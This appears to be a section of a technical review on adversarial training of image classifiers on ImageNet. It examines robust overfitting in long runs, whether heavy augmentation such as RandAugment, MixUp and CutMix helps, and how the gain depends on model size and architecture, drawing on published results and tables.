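### Does robust accuracy fall late in a long run?

On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting began after the learning rate dropped. It still occurs in recent work on small datasets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a slight loss of robustness over 200 epochs of one-step training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and recommends early stopping. A 300-epoch cosine schedule has 57 epochs at a low learning rate, compared with 8 in the short run, so an ImageNet network has much more opportunity to overfit.

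In slides for their paper, Singh and colleagues state that their training scheme scales without overfitting, but they show no learning curve. Their tables list the most robust checkpoint of each run, not the last one, so they wouldn't show a decline late in training. For example, a network that peaked at epoch 270 and lost two points by epoch 300 would be listed with its accuracy at epoch 270. This selection doesn't inflate the reported accuracy, because they chose the checkpoints using images outside the test set.

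A large or early decline seems unlikely, though. At epoch 160, halfway down the cosine curve, the learning rate is still half its peak, and the network has not yet had the small updates that usually raise robust accuracy sharply. A checkpoint from that stage would probably not beat the best one from a complete 50-epoch run by 2 to 6 points, so the selected checkpoints probably come from late in training, which leaves little time for a decline.

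The published learning curves are of limited help. Liu and colleagues plot the robust accuracy of Swin-B under ten-step PGD during training with heavy augmentation, and they do not mention a late drop when discussing the curves. Debenedetti and colleagues plot accuracy on training and validation images for three sizes of XCiT trained with light augmentation, but only under one-step FGSM and for much shorter runs.

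A weak attack can miss a decline in robustness or even show an improvement. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained the larger XCiT-L12 with a one-step attack, it scored higher than XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD (52.2% to 51.5%) but lower under the stronger APGD (46.1% to 47.6%). The same reversal could happen between two checkpoints of one run, and a curve based on the weaker attack would then rise while real robustness fell.

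Checking for overfitting takes little compute. A ten-step attack on 4,000 held-out images takes 44,000 passes, about 1% of the 3.8 million in a training epoch with two attack steps. Reporting results for both the last and the best checkpoint would show whether early stopping still matters on ImageNet. It can matter in some conditions, since Rice and colleagues saw a ResNet-50 lose 22.8 points with continued training at a low learning rate.

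### The missing comparison

Testing whether long training and heavy augmentation depend on each other would take four runs of the same network, one for each combination of training length and augmentation. The table combines the runs that exist. Singh and colleagues trained the ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T networks with clean initialisation. Liu and colleagues trained the Swin-S networks from random weights and used three attack steps and 1,000 test images.

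| Network | Augmentation | 50 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | crop-only | 39.1% | no run |
| ViT-S | heavy | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | crop-only | 41.6% | no run |
| ConvNeXt-T | heavy | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| Swin-S | no RandAugment or MixUp | no run | 48.7% |
| Swin-S | RandAugment and MixUp | no run | 54.9% |

There is no result for ViT-S trained for 300 epochs with crops alone, so the existing runs don't show whether its 4.8-point gain required heavy augmentation. If crop-only training also reached 44%, the gain would be due to longer training alone. If the network overfitted and stayed near 39%, the whole gain would depend on heavy augmentation.

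Of the three, only Swin-S has 300-epoch results. Liu and colleagues report a 300-epoch schedule for transformers trained from random weights, and they changed one type of setting at a time, so the two Swin-S runs should be equally long. RandAugment and MixUp together added 6.2 points, which is the best evidence that heavy augmentation helps in a long run.

The Swin-S result doesn't show that the benefit of heavy augmentation grows with the length of training, because there are no 50-epoch runs to compare it with. Swin-S also reduces its resolution in stages, like ConvNeXt-T, which already benefited from heavy augmentation after 50 epochs. The result may not carry over to ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt, where the uncertainty is greatest.

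### Long runs with lighter augmentation

The other evidence comes from EasyRobust, a software library that includes robust ImageNet models. Its Swin-S reached 46.76% robust accuracy and its Swin-B 47.42%. The library's developers told Debenedetti and colleagues by e-mail that both networks trained for 300 epochs with light augmentation and a small change to the lighting, but without strong augmentation.

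The published accounts of these models conflict. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also gives 300 epochs for transformers, but reports removing only RandAugment and Cutout for adversarial training, so MixUp and CutMix presumably stayed on. Singh and colleagues list the same models with 90 epochs and three attack steps, although *EasyRobust* gives 90 epochs as the schedule for convolutional networks.

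The accuracies fit the e-mailed description better. EasyRobust's Swin-S has 73.4% clean and 46.8% robust accuracy. These figures are close to those of the Swin-S that Liu and colleagues trained without RandAugment or MixUp, but the robust accuracy is about eight points lower than that of the Swin-S they trained with both. If the EasyRobust network did train with MixUp, some other setting must account for most of that difference.

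The next table compares more EasyRobust models with models of the same architectures in the ARES benchmark of Liu and colleagues. The ARES figures come from 1,000 images and the EasyRobust figures from 5,000.

| Network | Epochs | EasyRobust | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-S | 300 | 46.8% | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | 300 | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| ViT-B | 300 | 43.0% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 90 and 95 | 34.9% | 34.1% |
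| ResNet-101 | 90 and 95 | 41.0% | 42.2% |

EasyRobust trained its ResNets with only cropping and flipping, while ARES seems to have kept its heavy augmentation, yet the two groups' ResNet results are equal within sampling error. A general weakness in EasyRobust's software is therefore unlikely to explain the large gaps for the transformers. One would expect those gaps if lighter augmentation worsens results in long runs but makes little difference in runs of about 90 epochs.

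This comparison is still weak evidence, because the architecture changes along with the training length. The two groups' transformer recipes also differ in weight decay, learning rate and batch size, and EasyRobust's recipe includes stochastic depth. Some of these differences may matter as much as the augmentation.

No study published by late 2026 appears to have trained the same ImageNet network on both short and long schedules with both kinds of augmentation. Producing the two missing 300-epoch results for ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T would take two runs of 900 passes per image, or about 80 hours each on the hardware Debenedetti and colleagues used.

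## Model size, architecture and the gain from heavy augmentation

Network size affects the gain from augmentation in ordinary training and in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A common explanation for the conflicting results on heavy augmentation is that large networks benefit from it and small ones do not. For adversarial training on ImageNet, however, nobody has published a comparison of light and heavy augmentation on the same large network. Among small networks, the gain varies widely between architectures of nearly the same size.

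### The capacity argument

Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that heavy augmentation uses up capacity that adversarial training already needs. MixUp or CutMix could blend any of about 800 billion pairs of the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet-1k, and the network must correctly classify every point within ε of each blend it trains on.

A small network might have too little capacity to overfit, so it would gain nothing from using heavy augmentation to reduce overfitting. A large network can both fit and memorise more of the adversarial images, so it should lose less from augmentation and gain more.

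This can be written as a sum. Let F be a network's robust accuracy on its unaugmented training images, and G the gap between F and its robust accuracy on test images. Switching from light to heavy augmentation then changes robust test accuracy by

$$\Delta = \big(G_{\text{light}} - G_{\text{heavy}}\big) - \big(F_{\text{light}} - F_{\text{heavy}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the reduction in overfitting, and the second is the loss of fit. In a made-up example, heavy augmentation lowers a small network's F from 45% to 40% and its gap from 3 points to 1, so its test accuracy falls from 42% to 39%. The same augmentation lowers a large network's F from 70% to 66% and its gap from 18 points to 10, so its test accuracy rises from 52% to 56%.

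F depends on more than the number of parameters. A network that learns slowly, or trains for too few epochs, can have a low F even with many parameters. By this argument, the gain should grow with size only if architecture and training stay the same.

The CutMix experiments on CIFAR-10 by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues nearly meet this condition. The gain in robust accuracy was about two points for the small ResNets and about three for the Wide ResNets, which is good evidence for the capacity argument on small images.

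### Size and augmentation in ordinary training

*How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough study of model size and augmentation, but it involves no adversarial attacks. It covers ViTs with 5.8 million to 307 million parameters, along with hybrids that put a ViT on top of a ResNet. The study tests seven strengths of augmentation, from none to strong RandAugment with MixUp. Each strength is combined with two values of weight decay and with either both or neither of two forms of regularisation that switch off random parts of the network, which gives 28 configurations.

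On ImageNet-1k, with 300 epochs of training, almost any augmentation or regularisation helped models of every size. ImageNet-21k is about ten times larger, so 30 epochs on it take roughly the same compute. With that schedule, augmentation and regularisation hurt all but the largest models. With 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k, they helped more of the models but still hurt the smaller ones.

In ordinary training, the model size at which augmentation starts to help depends on how much data the network has to fit and how long it trains. Adversarial training on ImageNet-1k may resemble ordinary training on ImageNet-21k in this respect, because the attack makes the training set much harder to fit. That would explain why heavy augmentation did not help ViT-S in 50 epochs, but not why ConvNeXt-T, which is only slightly larger, gained about five points in the same number of epochs.

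### The ViT-B run behind the claim

The claim about large models in adversarial training comes mainly from *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*. Its ViT-B has 86 million parameters, and the recipe follows one for ordinary training:

- **Schedule:** 300 epochs from random weights, with a learning rate that rises for 20 epochs and then follows a cosine curve down.
- **Optimiser:** AdamW with momentum terms of 0.9 and 0.95, a weight decay of 0.3 and a batch size of 4,096. The base learning rate of 0.0001 is scaled up in proportion to the batch size.
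- **Augmentation:** random crops, MixUp, CutMix, and RandAugment with two operations, magnitude 9 and a "random probability" of 0.5. The recipe does not list Random Erasing.
- **Regularisation:** label smoothing of 0.1, stochastic depth of 0.1 and weight averaging with a decay rate of 0.9999.
- **Attack:** two PGD steps of 2.5/255 each.

Reproducing this run requires care with the learning rate. The usual scaling rule, with a reference batch of 256, would give a peak of 0.0016, but Singh and colleagues describe their own peak of 0.001 as slightly higher than the one in this run.

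Singh and colleagues list the network at 76.62% clean and 53.50% robust accuracy, slightly below the 76.88% and 54.15% in the original study. The lower figures are better for comparison with their other results. Singh and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may come from the test images, since the original study used the whole validation set for its main results.

The light recipe's best network, XCiT-L12, reached 47.60%, 5.9 points below ViT-B. Both networks trained from random weights with two attack steps. But ViT-B trained for 300 epochs instead of 110 (900 passes per image instead of 330), and the architectures differ, so its lead may not come from the augmentation.

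Other heavily augmented ViT-Bs did worse. Liu and colleagues trained one for 300 epochs from random weights, with three attack steps but without CutMix, and it reached 49.7% on 1,000 images. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B reached 50.0% after 50 epochs from clean initialisation.

Large models can also fail to converge. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of architectures and training techniques, reports that ViT-B did not converge when trained on adversarial examples alone with the best augmentation settings for ordinary ViT training. The paper's explanation is that the augmented adversarial examples were too difficult to fit. Training worked with a gentler scheme and a perturbation budget of only 0.5/255.

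### Size under the light and heavy recipes

If heavy augmentation mainly helps large networks, its advantage over light augmentation should grow with network size. Liu and colleagues used the same 1,000 images to test their own networks, trained with heavy augmentation, and the three XCiT networks trained with the light recipe. Each row of the table shows the robust accuracy of networks of roughly similar size.

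| Parameters | XCiT, light | ViT, heavy | ConvNeXt, heavy | Swin, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 26 million | 43.1% (S12) | 43.7% (S) | | |
| 46 to 50 million | 47.0% (M12) | | 54.3% (S) | 55.6% (S) |
| 87 to 104 million | 49.6% (L12) | 49.7% (B) | 56.8% (B) | 57.3% (B) |
| about 198 million | | | 60.1% (L) | 62.3% (L) |

Robust accuracy rises with size under both recipes. The heavily augmented ConvNeXt is 7.3 points ahead of XCiT in the second row and 7.2 points ahead in the third. Swin's lead shrinks from 8.6 to 7.7 points. ViT is level with XCiT at both sizes where they can be compared. The lead over XCiT does not grow with size for any of these architectures, and it varies much more between architectures than between sizes.

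This comparison depends on the number of attack steps used in training. On RobustBench's 5,000 images, the light recipe reached 41.78% with XCiT-S12 and 45.24% with XCiT-M12, both trained with one attack step, and 47.60% with XCiT-L12, trained with two. With one step, XCiT-L12 reached only 43.78%, less than XCiT-M12, which is half its size. If all three XCiT networks had trained with one step, the lead of the heavily augmented networks would have grown with size. Liu and colleagues used three steps throughout.

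The base-size networks also score higher on the larger test set. Singh and colleagues measured Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B at 55.82% and Swin-B at 56.16%, both more than eight points above XCiT-L12.

Large networks may need stronger training attacks regardless of augmentation. In another experiment, *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* trained a ViT-B on both clean and attacked images, with a separate input vector to mark each kind. Training with either of two one-step attacks left the model with no robustness, while two steps gave 49.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD and five gave 50.3%. The training set-up is unusual, but together with the XCiT-L12 result it suggests that comparisons between model sizes should use at least two attack steps in training.

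### Size in short runs

Singh and colleagues also trained heavily augmented networks of three sizes for 50 epochs, all with clean initialisation and two attack steps.

| Architecture | Small | Medium | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 46.5% (T, 29 million) | 52.3% (S, 50 million) | 54.3% (B, 89 million) |
| ViT | 39.2% (S, 22 million) | 47.2% (M, 39 million) | 50.0% (B, 87 million) |

The ViTs gained 10.8 points from small to base, and the ConvNeXts gained 7.8. Larger networks would also outperform smaller ones with light augmentation, so these gains don't establish that heavy augmentation suits large networks. Singh and colleagues trained no crop-only versions of the medium and base networks, so the gain from heavy augmentation at those sizes is unknown.

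The ViTs also started from different weights. ViT-S started from DeiT weights and ViT-M from weights trained with the newer DeiT-3 recipe, so some of the eight-point jump from ViT-S to ViT-M may come from better starting weights. The name of ViT-B's starting weights matches those of the models Steiner and colleagues released.

Longer training narrows the gap between ViT-S and ViT-B. With a ConvStem, ViT-B led ViT-S by 8.6 points after 50 epochs and by 6.6 points after the long runs (250 epochs for ViT-B and 300 for ViT-S). For ConvNeXt with a ConvStem, the lead of B over T hardly changed, from 6.9 to 6.7 points. So part of ViT-S's deficit after 50 epochs comes from short training rather than limited capacity.

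### Similar size, different gain

Among networks of 22 to 29 million parameters, the effect of heavy augmentation ranges from a large loss for XCiT-S12 to a clear gain for ConvNeXt-T. Size can't explain this, because XCiT-S12 falls between ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T and did worse than either. But XCiT-S12 was also trained differently, from random weights with a one-step attack, while the other two had clean initialisation and a two-step attack.

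Results within the XCiT family also go against the claim. Heavy augmentation lowered robust accuracy by 3.8 points for XCiT-N12 (3 million parameters) and by 9.4 points for XCiT-S12 (26 million). According to the capacity argument, the smaller network should have lost more. The comparison is imperfect because XCiT-N12 trained on 100 classes and XCiT-S12 on all 1,000. The smaller dataset may have offset XCiT-N12's lower capacity.

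RandAugment also hurt the ViT-B that Mo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. That network has more than 1,700 parameters per training image, so the type of augmentation and the short training schedule are more likely causes than a shortage of parameters.

Whether a network reduces its resolution in stages partly matches whether it gained from heavy augmentation. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-S are staged in this way, and both gained. ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S are not, and neither gained in 50 epochs. Since the isotropic ConvNeXt-S is convolutional, convolutions alone are not enough to produce a gain. PoolFormer-M12 is an exception to the pattern, because it is staged but did about equally well with light and heavy augmentation. Staged networks may gain because they fit attacked images faster.

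### Which settings differ between the runs

The next table lists the main comparisons, each between a run with lighter augmentation and one with heavier augmentation. In the first four rows, augmentation is the main change. In the remaining rows, at least two other settings also change.

| Comparison | Robust accuracy | Parameters (millions) | Architecture | Starting weights | Epochs | Attack steps |
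|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12, light to heavy | 38.8% → 29.4% | 26 | same | same | same | same |
| ViT-S, crop-only to heavy | 39.1% → 39.2% | 22 | same | same | same | same |
| ConvNeXt-T, crop-only to heavy | 41.6% → 46.5% | 29 | same | same | same | same |
| Swin-S, adding RandAugment and MixUp | 48.7% → 54.9% | about 50 | same | same | same | same |
| ConvNeXt-T, light recipe to heavy | 44.4% → 46.5% | 29 | same | random → ordinarily trained | 110 → 50 | 1 → 2 |
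| ViT-S, light recipe to heavy | 37.9% → 44.0% | 22 | same | random → ordinarily trained | 110 → 300 | 1 → 2 |
| XCiT-L12 light to ViT-B heavy | 47.6% → 53.5% | 104 → 87 | differs | same | 110 → 300 | same |
| XCiT-L12 light to ConvNeXt-B heavy | 47.6% → 55.8% | 104 → 89 | differs | same | 110 → 300 | 2 → 3 |
| XCiT-L12 light to Swin-B heavy | 47.6% → 56.2% | 104 → 88 | differs | same | 110 → 300 | 2 → 3 |

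The largest network in the first four rows, Swin-S, has about 50 million parameters. In every comparison that involves a larger network, the architecture and the length of training also differ. Swin-S gained the most of the four, which fits the claim, but it also trained for 300 epochs, while ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T trained for 50.

The two ViT rows are the most useful for testing the claim. Its main support is ViT-B's 5.9-point lead over XCiT-L12, but the small ViT-S gained about as much as the large network, improving by 6.1 points when it went from the light recipe to a long run with heavy augmentation. Clean initialisation is unlikely to account for most of this improvement, because Liu and colleagues' ViT-S reached a similar 43.7% from random weights.

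No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied model size and augmentation together in ImageNet adversarial training. The closest, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), compares existing models trained on 1.2 million to 5 billion images but does not test augmentation at different model sizes.

Singh and colleagues have already trained ViT-M, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-S and ConvNeXt-B with heavy augmentation, so training each for 50 epochs with light augmentation would give a direct comparison. The four new runs would take slightly less computation than two 300-epoch runs of ConvNeXt-T. ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T already have crop-only results, but each would also need a run with light augmentation.

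### Very large networks and datasets

Wang and colleagues trained much larger networks with a two-stage method called AdvXL. On ImageNet-1k, the first stage lasts 200 epochs and uses a one-step attack on images of 112 × 112 pixels, which need about a quarter of the usual computation. A short second stage uses full-size images and a three-step attack. The paper lists the second stage as 20 epochs in one place and as 38.4 million images in another, which would be 30 epochs.

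For ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k, they used RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix, stochastic depth and weight decay. They did not test lighter augmentation. For web-scale data, they followed a recipe for training models on images and captions, and did not name any augmentation. Their record of 71.0% comes from this web-scale training, so it is weak evidence on whether heavy augmentation helps large networks. That network trained on 5.12 billion images at 84 × 84 pixels, about four passes through a dataset of 1.3 billion, before two short stages at higher resolution. Memorisation is probably a minor problem with so few repetitions.

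The ImageNet results show the limits of heavy augmentation for the largest networks. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Network | ImageNet-1k | With ImageNet-21k, longer training |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 52.5% | |
| ViT-L | 54.7% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | 54.9% | 60.5% |

On ImageNet-1k, replacing ViT-L with the larger ViT-H raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21k and longer training, the gain was 2.2 points. More data helped even without longer training: ViT-L rose from 54.7% to 56.1% when it trained on the larger dataset for the same number of images. Heavy augmentation therefore didn't supply enough variety for ViT-H to make use of its size. This fits the capacity argument's claim that large networks need more varied data, but measuring how much heavy augmentation contributed would require runs with light augmentation.

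The best architecture also changed with scale. On ImageNet-1k, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 54.2% to 52.5%. After training on 400 million web images, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%, although ViT-L also has about 50% more parameters. An architecture's advantage in small ImageNet runs may not carry over to larger ones, and the same could be true of its response to augmentation.
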